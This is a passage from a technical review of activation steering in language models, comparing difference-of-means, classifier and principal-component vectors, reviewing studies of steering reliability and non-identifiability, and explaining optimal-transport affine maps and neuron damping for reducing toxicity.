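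Both coordinates differ by 2 between the sets, but the second has four times the variance, so the classifier gives it a quarter of the weight it gives the first. This weighting is sensible for telling the sets apart, but a shift in the classifier's direction that closes the gap in the first coordinate closes only a quarter of the gap in the second.

Now suppose the examples come in pairs whose differences have mean $(2,2)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(0.1, 5)$. Every pair moves by nearly the same amount along the first axis, while the movement along the second varies widely. Centred principal components pick the second axis, $(0,1)$, and miss the reliable change completely. With alternating signs, the matrix to analyse becomes

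$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.1 & 4 \\ 4 & 9 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its first principal component is about $(0.49, 0.87)$, some 16° from the difference of means.

The table gives the position of the source mean after each shift. The middle column uses $\lambda = 1$ and the vector's usual length, which is one standard deviation over both sets combined for the classifier and 1 for the principal components. The next column uses the strength that brings the source mean closest to the target mean.

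| Vector | At $\lambda = 1$ | At the best $\lambda$ | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Classifier normal | (1.58, 0.39) | (2.35, 0.59) | 1.46 |
| Principal component, centred | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| Principal component, alternating signs | (0.49, 0.87) | (1.33, 2.38) | 0.77 |

Only the difference of means reaches the target mean, at $\lambda = 1$. Whether that makes it the best steering vector depends on how the rest of the network uses each coordinate. If the behaviour depended only on the first coordinate, the classifier's vector would change the behaviour more efficiently and disturb the second coordinate less.

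### Im and Li's analysis

Im and Li start from an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector, $b^i = a^i + v^*$. A good estimator should return $v^*$. The difference of means does so exactly, even from a single pair. Centred principal component analysis of the differences finds no direction, because identical differences have no variation. The alternating-sign version avoids this problem and would recover the direction of $v^*$, but not its length or sign. Im and Li also consider the first principal component of all the activations, source and target together. This is the direction in which the data vary most, which may reflect a feature such as topic and be nearly at right angles to $v^*$.

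The classifier's result depends on how long it trains. If its weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\eta}{4}(\bar b - \bar a),$$

which has exactly the direction of the mean difference. Further training turns the vector towards whatever separates the examples best. In the two-dimensional case, it starts at 45° to the first axis and ends near 14°. The drift can be worse with few examples, since a classifier with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples can usually separate them perfectly in many ways. Its length is also unrelated to the distance between the sets, and scaling it by a standard deviation does not fix that.

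For the general case, Im and Li prove that the difference of means minimises the expected squared distance between a shifted source activation and its partner:

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\|b - (a + v)\|^2.$$

The gradient with respect to $v$ is $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}(b-a)$, so the minimum is at $v = \mathbb{E}(b-a)$, because an average minimises squared error. This holds for any pairing of the examples, but the remaining error depends on the pairing. It is 5.1 for the pairs in the example above and 10 for randomly shuffled pairs. Only experiments can show whether a smaller squared distance produces better behaviour.

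### The experiments

Im and Li compared the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat using seven behaviours, including refusal, survival instinct and wealth seeking. They applied every vector to the residual stream at layer 13 and chose its strength on validation questions, from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the model chose the answer showing the behaviour this often:

| Vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
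|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.9% | 18.3% |
| Classifier normal | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Principal component of differences | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Principal component of all activations | 53.1% | 44.6% |

A good vector should give a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. The difference of means had the best accuracy on all seven behaviours in both directions. Some of the margins are small, such as 62% against 56% on wealth seeking, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

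It is less clear that the vector's direction explains the result. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 and the classifier's vector to a length of one standard deviation, but left the difference of means at its natural length. They report that on corrigibility the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. A multiplier of at most 3 may not have made up for this. On refusal, adding and subtracting the principal component of differences both gave 64%. Either a shift too small to matter or a useless direction would produce this result, and comparing the vectors at equal lengths would separate the two explanations. The classifier test also left out the selection of attention heads, so it is weak evidence about inference-time intervention as Li and colleagues designed it.

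The multiple-choice ranking doesn't carry over cleanly to open-ended answers, where most people would want to use steering. GPT-4 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li measured each vector's effect as the difference in score between adding and subtracting it at strength 1. The difference of means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. The classifier sometimes led by a wide margin, with 7.58 points against 2.28 on corrigibility. Averaged over all seven behaviours, its effect was 1.65 points, compared with 1.09 for the difference of means.

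Xu and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA also complicate the ranking:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-1.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-1.5B, open answers | Llama-3.1-8B, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 55.1% | 50.6% | 27.2% | 43.5% |
| Difference of means | 60.1% | 56.8% | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| Principal component | 59.2% | 62.7% | 28.5% | 45.3% |
| Linear probe | 56.1% | 56.7% | 25.3% | 44.3% |

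The difference of means beat the other two vectors in three of the four comparisons, but the principal component won the fourth by almost 6 points. Xu and colleagues do not specify which variant of principal component analysis they used here. If it was the variant that subtracts midpoints, the principal component's good performance would be unsurprising, because it keeps the mean difference in the calculation.

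Im and Li also looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. Adding the difference of means lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, by 27 points on average, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by about 8. They point out that the estimation objective covers only the movement from source to target, not the effect on activations already in the target set. In the two-dimensional example, the shift that takes $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$ also takes $(2,2)$ to $(4,4)$.

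The size of this harm is uncertain, however, because the reported figures for refusal seem to conflict. The reported drop on questions that started with the desired answer on top is 33.5 points, so these questions can average at most 66.5% after steering. The average over all refusal questions could then reach the reported 87.5% only if no more than about 37% of them started that way. But the principal component vectors, which hardly moved the model on refusal, left its accuracy around 64%, which suggests that the share was much higher. Perhaps the two tests used different steering strengths.

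### Why matching means is the smallest change

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, reached the same vector from a different requirement. They asked which affine map $T(a) = Wa + c$ changes the source activations least while giving them the same mean as the target activations:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\|T(a) - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,T(a) = \mu_b,$$

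where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the source and target means. The answer is $W = \mathbf{I}$ and $c = \mu_b - \mu_a$, which is a constant shift by the difference of means. Singh and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument also works. For any map that satisfies the constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|T(a) - a\|^2 = \|\mu_b - \mu_a\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\big(T(a) - a\big).$$

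The constraint fixes the first term. The second measures how much the displacement varies between activations, and is zero only if they all move by the same vector. In the two-dimensional example, the smallest total is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, and any map that moves some activations differently from others gives a larger total.

Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the steered source activations and the target activations have equal means, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than by ignoring the activations. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed, because a constant shift leaves the spread and shape of the source distribution unchanged. For example, if a coordinate has variance 1 in the source set and 4 in the target set, its variance in the source set will still be 1 after the shift.

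The theorem holds whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Inferring from equal means that the steered activations are distributed like target activations requires a further assumption, that the target distribution is a translation of the source distribution. The two-dimensional example satisfies this assumption if both sets are Gaussian, since they share a covariance.

Real source and target activations often differ in more than their means. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations on their biographies, and measured the gap between men and women in how often it recognised the true profession. Shifting the men's activations so that their mean matched the women's reduced this gap from 0.168 to 0.094 with GPT-2, but only from 0.143 to 0.139 with Llama 2 7B, so gender evidently affected more than the mean.

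They also tested the shift on toxic text from GPT-2 large, using non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.25 to 0.16, and perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0. Matching the covariances as well lowered the probability to 0.09. They shifted only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The theorem likewise covers the case where source activations move and target activations stay fixed. Contrastive activation addition usually moves both, so the theorem's guarantee of a smallest change doesn't apply to its usual form.

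### Choosing the strength

The formula $T(a) = a + \lambda v$ does not limit $\lambda$. When $v$ is the difference of means, $\lambda = 1$ moves the source mean to the target mean, and larger values move it past the target. In the two-dimensional example, $\lambda = 3$ moves the source mean to $(6,6)$. It is then twice as far from the target mean as it was before steering, and four standard deviations beyond the target mean on the first coordinate.

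For a classifier's normal or a principal component, even $\lambda = 1$ is arbitrary, because the vector's length is set by a scaling convention. Multipliers are therefore not comparable between methods. Doubling a unit vector may give a very different shift from doubling a difference of means. It would be fairer to compare $\|\lambda v\|$, the distance the activation moves.

Matching the mean also doesn't guarantee the desired behaviour, particularly if $v$ comes from answer letters and the model is writing free text. Researchers therefore search for a strength that works. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tunes the strength together with the layer and typically settles on a value below 15. Li and colleagues sweep over $\alpha$ and the number of heads, and acknowledge that they have no theoretical argument for the best values. Panickssery and colleagues narrowed an initially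 wide range of multipliers because both GPT-4 and human readers found that large ones made the text worse.

The search adds considerable computation to a method whose vector takes minutes to calculate. Trying six strengths at each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B means testing 192 settings, and each test requires running the steered model and scoring its output. The best setting also depends on what the user wants. Li and colleagues found that a stronger push towards truth made the model less helpful. A model can avoid being wrong by replying "I have no comment", so they scored answers for being informative as well as true. They suggest a higher $\alpha$ for users who are especially worried about false answers and a lower one for those who also need useful replies.

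Even a careful search finds only a strength that works on average for the prompts tested. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, adding a constant vector does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. The same $\lambda$ may be too weak to make the model refuse a prompt it would readily answer, and stronger than needed for one it would refuse anyway.

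## When a constant shift fails on new inputs

A steering vector comes from one set of inputs, and people use it on others. For a small shift, a little calculus gives the condition for success. Let $m(x)$ be the model's preference for the target answer on input $x$: the target answer's logit minus the source answer's, where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation at the steered layer, adding $\lambda v$ changes the preference by

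$$\Delta m(x) \approx \lambda\, g(x)^\top v.$$

Steering helps on this input only if $g(x)^\top v$ is positive, but the difference of means is computed only from activations and labels, not from $g$. For the vector to work on new inputs anyway, three conditions must hold. The differences within pairs must point in roughly the same direction, since otherwise their average resembles none of them. The source and target activations must be separated along $v$. The later layers must also respond to movement along $v$, because a direction can track the label perfectly and still have no effect on the output.

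*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive activation addition on two chat models and found that its effect varied greatly between inputs, partly because the models favoured particular answers such as "A" or "Yes". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other. Vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but for several concepts they did not. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) linked these failures to the geometry of the training activations. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives the fullest account of that work.

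### Inputs on which steering works backwards

Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and opinions. In one dataset, on short-term thinking, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For each dataset, Braun computed a difference of means at layer 13 from 250 pairs, then added it with $\lambda = 1$ on 500 other questions.

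Steering raised the preference for the target answer on average, but lowered it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was roughly half in the six datasets that responded worst.

A positive average effect can hide inputs on which the shift has the opposite effect. If two questions in three gain 2 logits and the third loses 1, the mean effect is still +1. If the effects are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of negative effects is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If that share is one third, the mean is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

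Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, at least while the approximation above holds, because it multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor and pushes the backward inputs further backward. But Braun counted any drop in preference, however small, so many of these questions may have kept the same answer.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.4 million steered free-text responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts at many strengths. A judge model counted a response as a success if it was coherent, answered the prompt and showed the concept. Excluding cases where the unsteered model already succeeded, only 11% to 23% of responses across the strengths tested were successes, depending on the model and the type of vector. As $\lambda$ rises, responses first lack the concept, then sometimes show it, then become incoherent. The useful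 range of $\lambda$ differs a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts it is very narrow, so a strength tuned on one concept may fall outside the range for another.

### Agreement and separation

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict which datasets respond to steering. The first is how well the pair differences $d^i = b^i - a^i$ agree with their average $v$, measured by the mean cosine similarity:

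$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{v^\top d^i}{\|v\|\,\|d^i\|}.$$

Datasets with higher $c$ had larger steering effects and fewer backward inputs, and both correlations were statistically significant.

When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes their average $v$ shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as $v$ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, $c$ would be exactly the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. These values correspond to angles of about 60° and more than 75°. (Completely unrelated differences would still give about $1/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.06$, since each one contributes to the average.) So even in the most steerable datasets, an individual difference contains a great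 deal besides the shared direction.

The second property is the separation of the two groups along $v$. With 500 source and 500 target activations per dataset, Braun projected each activation onto the line through the two means and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\bar p_b - \bar p_a|}{\sqrt{(s_a^2 + s_b^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar p$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions on the line. For two bell curves of equal width, a cut halfway between the means sorts 98% of activations correctly at $d' = 4$ and 69% at $d' = 1$. Like $c$, $d'$ correlated significantly with both the size and the reliability of the effect.

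Part of the link with effect size is automatic, because disagreement makes $v$ shorter and a shorter vector at $\lambda = 1$ moves the activation less. But shortening $v$ can't change the sign of $g(x)^\top v$, so length alone doesn't explain why these datasets also have more inputs that steering pushes backward.

Braun repeated the separation test along directions from two linear classifiers and concluded that separation along any direction predicts success. That conclusion seems too strong, because even a dataset that steers badly separated almost completely along the classifiers' directions, as one would expect with only 1,000 activations and 4,096 coordinates. Separation along one of the two directions also showed no significant correlation with separation along $v$. It is safer to conclude that separation along the steering vector itself predicts success.

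The basic pattern holds beyond one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_a + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_b},$$

which compares the squared distance between the means with the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability, the slope of the average preference against $\lambda$, ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. For the agreement measure $c$ the range was 0.63 to 0.82. The correlations stayed at 0.65 or above after controlling for dataset or for layer, so the result isn't just that some datasets or layers are easier than others.

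To find out why, they built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus random noise features. In these activations, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well $v$ aligned with the true feature. This is suggestive, but the noise in such a setup presumably tilts $v$ only through chance differences between the samples. Braun's vectors had little of this sampling error. In most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. Some of these vectors still steered badly.

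### The limits of a linear approximation

Braun's explanation is that adding a constant is too simple a map. Some behaviours may require a different change for each input, in which case no single direction will work, however precisely one estimates it. How far to move each input seems to be less of a problem, since the lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable datasets.

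Low agreement has another possible cause, though. Each difference can be written as $d^i = v + e^i$, where the remainder $e^i$ may be a part of the behaviour that $v$ misses or irrelevant variation that later layers ignore. Both lower $c$, but only the first calls for a more complex map. Braun didn't fit such a map, so the thesis doesn't establish which explanation is right. Braun also acknowledges that the correlations don't establish a cause.

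Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in the target prompts and discouraged it in the source prompts. These additions raised the agreement among differences, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and each shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on between 29% and 43% of test questions. Agreement probably rose because the added text contributes much the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference is related to how the model answers a plain question. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning sign when comparing datasets built in the same way, but agreement is a poor target to optimise.

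### Directions that the output ignores

Separation and agreement describe only the activations. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to test what the network does with them. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. If the correct next word ranks first, the information is already in a form that the output step can use. Billa compared this with a small network trained to recover the word from the same activation.

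At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained network recovered the right word more than 70% of the time in all five families of tasks, including arithmetic and capital cities. The logit lens did not in any of them, and steering with a difference of means had no effect at that layer. Steering began to work only in later layers, where the logit lens also succeeded. Across 24 families of two-way concepts, a family's best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. For example, continents were easy to steer, while odd versus even numbers were almost impossible.

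Billa uses this to distinguish three cases. If the trained network fails, the concept is absent and no method can steer it. If only the trained network succeeds, a difference of means will fail but a nonlinear method might work. If the logit lens succeeds, a difference of means is enough.

The scheme fits single-word answers better than broader behaviours, because for single-word answers the logit lens measures something very close to the outcome. Billa's refusal vector worked at a middle layer, and the justification was that the two groups were well separated, not that the logit lens could decode them. The trained network may also learn answers that the model doesn't have. On capital cities, the network was 100% accurate, while the model was only 60% accurate.

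### Different vectors, same behaviour

Even when a vector works, its success doesn't single it out. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the same approximation as above, applied to all the logits $o$ at once:

$$o(x, \lambda v) \approx o(x, 0) + \lambda J(x)\, v,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ collects the gradients of every logit. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x) v_0 = 0$, then

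$$J(x)(v + \beta v_0) = J(x)\, v$$

for every number $\beta$, and infinitely many vectors produce the same output. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the output depends only on the first. Then $(2, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -5)$ all steer identically, and no amount of testing the model's answers will tell them apart.

The algebra is sound, but it requires a $v_0$ that has no effect on the output for any prompt, and $J$ changes with the prompt. The evidence that such directions are plentiful is weaker than Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. They found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But a direction along which activations rarely vary could still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they didn't check whether these directions do.

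Their main experiment adds a random perpendicular vector to $v$ and compares the resulting text on five traits, such as politeness. The average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. But the added vector had length 1 while $v$ kept its natural length, so the perturbation may have been tiny relative to $v$. When they instead added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$, the logits moved 85% to 105% as much as they did under steering itself on Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much on Llama. They note that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits even more. This is expected, because the replacement is a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. Adding the perpendicular vector should therefore have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing $v$, and on Qwen the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

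Braun's seven kinds of prompt are better evidence for the weaker claim that quite different vectors can do about equally well. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they all tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions were much less alike, and some were even negatively correlated, so vectors with similar averages failed on different inputs.

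Non-identifiability is mostly harmless for control. Someone who wants polite answers can use any vector that produces them, and Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that the vectors work. But two vectors can be called equivalent only for the prompts, strengths and outputs that someone has compared, so a replacement vector needs its own tests.

The consequence is more serious for interpretation. If adding a vector makes a model polite, we can't infer from the outputs alone that the model represents politeness along that vector. Such a direction may still exist, and other evidence can narrow the possibilities.

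*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steered activations with those the model produces when it does the task unaided. The steering vectors, averaged from the outputs of selected attention heads, made Qwen put verbs in the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. They were respectively 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activation, and had very little effect when scaled down to natural size. Copying the natural activation into the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it into all the remaining layers. Steering had evidently worked without recreating the model's usual state. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering was strong there, so the results show that this can happen but not how common it is.

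### What better data and richer maps can fix

Better examples would improve these vectors when the fault lies in the examples, such as an imbalance in answer letters. Collecting more pairs won't do much once the vector has stabilised. It is less clear whether choosing different pairs helps. Braun's more elaborate prompts made no clear difference, whereas Ye and colleagues tripled their success rate by subtracting a closely matched prompt. Careful data may improve a bad vector but add little to a decent one. The two studies also measured different things, since Braun tested only multiple-choice answers.

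If the direction is right but the strength is wrong, the fix may take less work. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few generated tokens whether a response would show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. On concepts it had never seen, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is accurate enough to speed up the search for a good $\lambda$ considerably.

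The other reply is to use a more flexible map. *IDEEA* (2026) says the central limitation of a fixed vector is that it is the same for every input. A map that varies with the input could in principle correct the cases where a constant shift has the opposite of its intended effect. But such a map has more parameters to estimate, so it can fit a small training set well and fail on other inputs. It also can't supply a concept that the activation doesn't contain. And it makes the problem of interpretation worse, because allowing more flexible maps increases the number that produce the same output.

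## Affine maps that match the target distribution

A constant shift moves the mean of the source activations but doesn't change their spread. The next simplest map also rescales them. For one coordinate, it is $T(a) = wa + c$, where $w$ widens or narrows the source distribution and $c$ shifts it. In Linear-AcT, Rodríguez and colleagues use optimal transport to choose both numbers. They compare it with Mean-AcT, which fixes $w = 1$ and so adds the difference of means. This comparison tests fairly directly whether the spread matters.

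### Optimal transport on one coordinate

A map that turns the source values 0 and 1 into the target values 4 and 5 can send 0 to 4 and 1 to 5, or 0 to 5 and 1 to 4. Both maps produce exactly the target set. In optimal transport, the better map is the one that moves the values less, usually measured by the sum of the squared distances. Keeping the order gives $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$ and swapping it gives $5^2 + 3^2 = 34$, so the map that keeps the order is better.

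Swapping always costs more. If $a_1 < a_2$ and $b_1 < b_2$, the extra cost is

$$(b_2-a_1)^2 + (b_1-a_2)^2 - (b_1-a_1)^2 - (b_2-a_2)^2 = 2(a_2-a_1)(b_2-b_1) > 0.$$

The cheapest map therefore sends the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the next smallest to the next smallest, and so on. For whole distributions, the same rule reads

$$T^*(a) = Q_b(F_a(a)),$$

where $F_a(a)$ is the share of source values at or below $a$, and $Q_b(u)$ is the value that a share $u$ of the target values lie at or below. An activation at the 90th percentile of the toxic sentences goes to the 90th percentile of the polite ones. For two samples of $n$ values each, the lowest average cost is

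$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(b^{(i)} - a^{(i)}\big)^2,$$

with bracketed superscripts for values in increasing order. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between the samples.

Vectors can't be sorted the way single numbers can, and the number of samples needed to estimate an optimal transport map grows very quickly with the number of coordinates. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore treat each coordinate separately. Storing a full quantile map for each coordinate at each layer would still take a lot of memory, so they use the best-fitting straight line instead.

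### Fitting the line

Linear-AcT sorts the source and target values of a coordinate, pairs them by rank, and fits the target values to the source values by least squares. With $m_a$ and $m_b$ for the two means, and tildes for sorted values with their mean subtracted,

$$w = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a^{(i)}\, \tilde b^{(i)}}{\sum_i \big(\tilde a^{(i)}\big)^2}, \qquad c = m_b - w\, m_a.$$

This is the formula in the version published at ICLR 2025. Rodríguez and colleagues misprinted the denominator in their first preprint, with target values where the source values should be.

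Suppose the source sample is $A = (0, 1, 2, 3)$ and the target sample is $B = (4, 5, 9, 10)$. Their means are 1.5 and 7, so the centred values are $(-1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-3, -2, 2, 3)$. The products of the paired centred values sum to 11, and the squares of the centred source values sum to 5, so $w = 11/5 = 2.2$ and $c = 7 - 2.2 \times 1.5 = 3.7$.

| | Values | Mean squared distance from target |
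|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 32.5 |
| After the mean shift | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 2.25 |
| After the affine map | 3.7, 5.9, 8.1, 10.3 | 0.45 |
| Target | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 0 |

The misprinted formula would give $w = 11/26 \approx 0.42$. This would narrow the distribution instead of widening it, and leave a distance of 4.4, which is larger than the distance a plain shift would leave.

Dividing the sums by the right standard deviations shows what $w$ measures:

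$$w = r\,\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sorted samples. If both distributions have the same shape, $r$ is close to 1 and $w$ is nearly the ratio of the standard deviations, which is the exact optimal transport map between two bell curves. Otherwise $r$ is lower, and the mapped sample comes out a little narrower than the target. In the example, $r$ is 0.965.

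The distance before steering also splits into parts:

$$W_2^2 = (m_b - m_a)^2 + (\sigma_b - \sigma_a)^2 + 2\sigma_a\sigma_b(1-r).$$

For these samples, the gap between the means contributes 30.25 to the total, the difference in spread about 2.05 and the difference in shape about 0.20. A mean shift removes only the gap between the means, but that gap accounts for 93% of the total here. Rescaling helps much only on coordinates where the difference in spread is comparable to the gap between the means.

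The 0.45 that remains after the affine map comes from the difference in shape between the mapped and target distributions. The target values form two clumps, but the map places 5.9 and 8.1 in the gap between them, and no affine map can reproduce that gap. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations have a single peak, with different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences, and an affine map handles that case well.

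### Strength between 0 and 1

Linear-AcT uses the blended form of the strength, which for an affine map works out as

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)a + \lambda(wa + c) = \big(1 + \lambda(w-1)\big)a + \lambda c.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the map in the example becomes $1.6a + 1.85$, and the mean and standard deviation are both halfway between their unsteered and fully steered values. The transport is complete at $\lambda = 1$, which is a theoretical reason to use 1 as the default strength and not exceed it.

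Rodríguez and colleagues present the bounded strength as an advantage over methods that multiply a vector by an arbitrary number. That is fair for a classifier's normal, whose length is a convention. For the difference of means it changes nothing, because

$$(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(a + v) = a + \lambda v$$

is the formula of contrastive activation addition. The value $\lambda = 1$ has a meaning there too, and nothing in either formula prevents someone from going higher.

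Raising the strength $\lambda$ above 1 is riskier with an affine map than with a mean shift. A mean shift at $\lambda = 2.5$ overshoots the target mean but keeps the differences between activations. An affine map with $w = 0.6$ on a coordinate multiplies those differences by $1 + 2.5 \times (0.6 - 1) = 0$, so every input gets the same value on that coordinate. At higher strengths, the factor becomes negative and the order of the activations reverses.

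### Values outside the observed range

When suppressing a concept, Linear-AcT does not change values outside the observed source range. This matters most when $w$ is above 1, because the map would otherwise move outliers further out. In the example, the affine map would move an activation of 20 to 47.7, while the mean shift would move it to 25.5.

Rodríguez and colleagues tried nine ranges on Gemma2-2B, from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit. Among the settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1, Linear-AcT had the lowest toxicity with the full observed range. Removing the limit raised perplexity further.

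This restriction makes the map jump at each end of the range. In the example, a value of 3 goes to 10.3 while a value of 3.1 stays at 3.1, so two nearly identical activations end up far apart and in reverse order. Rodríguez and colleagues drop the restriction when inducing a concept. Generic text usually varies more than text about one subject, so $w$ tends to be below 1 and the map moves outliers closer to the other values.

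### Storage and fusion into the weights

Linear-AcT stores two numbers per coordinate. For the 52 normalisation steps that follow a module in Gemma2-2B, this takes a little under a megabyte. Also storing the limits of the observed range doubles the size.

An operator who doesn't need to vary the strength can avoid even the small cost of applying the map. If the preceding linear step computes $\gamma x + \delta$, then applying $T_\lambda$ to its output gives

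$$\tilde w\gamma x + (\tilde w\delta + \lambda c), \qquad \tilde w = 1 + \lambda(w-1).$$

Fusing the map with a linear step in the model gives another linear step of the same size, so the new parameters can replace the old ones. The fused version can't include the range restriction, because a rule that depends on the size of the activation isn't affine. The toxicity experiments used that restriction, so fusing their maps would produce a somewhat different intervention from the one that gave the reported results.

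### Silencing and damping neurons

Several older methods also use the form $wa + c$, but they choose $w$ and $c$ by simpler rules and change only selected neurons (single coordinates of a layer's output).

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, looked for "expert" neurons, whose activations best predict whether a sentence contains a concept. To induce the concept, they fixed each expert at its average value on sentences that contain it, which means $w = 0$ and $c = m_b$. When they fixed 60 of the 414,720 neurons they examined in GPT-2 large for the concept "bird", a story that began "Once upon a time" went on to describe an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 fixed, the story ended by repeating the word "bird". The activation of a neuron with $w = 0$ no longer depends on the text, so the method works only if it fixes a small share of the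 neurons.

Det-zero, the version for suppression, sets the experts to zero, so $w = 0$ and $c = 0$. (Rodríguez and colleagues' table of related methods gives Det-zero the shift $m_b$, but that shift belongs to the 2021 method for inducing a concept.) In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing a few toxicity experts in MPT-7B, an open language model, made its text somewhat less toxic. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, perplexity and toxicity both rose. Multiplying the experts by 0.5 instead worked with up to about 4,000. Doing the same to random neurons raised perplexity and hardly changed toxicity, so the choice of neurons evidently mattered.

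Their main method, AurA, sets the damping from how well each neuron separates the two sets. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence activates the neuron more than a random non-toxic one. Neurons at or below 0.5 stay as they are. For the rest,

$$T(a) = wa, \qquad w = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5).$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, and a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, keeps none. The user doesn't have to choose a strength or a number of neurons, and the multiplier can be fused into the weights.

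On *RealToxicityPrompts*, AurA lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173, while Wikipedia perplexity rose from 6.24 to 6.96. AurA beat Det-zero on five of seven models, but on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, Det-zero reduced toxicity considerably more at about the same perplexity. Det-zero also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on common-sense questions by about 4 points, while AurA left it almost unchanged.

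Damping always moves an activation towards zero, wherever the target values are. If a neuron averages −1 on toxic sentences and −3 on polite ones, halving it moves the toxic average to −0.5, away from the target. This may do little harm, since AurA acts just before a non-linear step that in many models turns negative values into outputs near zero. AurA uses the target set only to choose which neurons to damp and by how much. In the 2024 comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues, AurA was among the gentlest methods but also among the weaker ones, halving Gemma2-2B's toxicity rate to 2.12% and lowering MMLU accuracy by only 0.1 points.

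### What coordinate-wise maps miss

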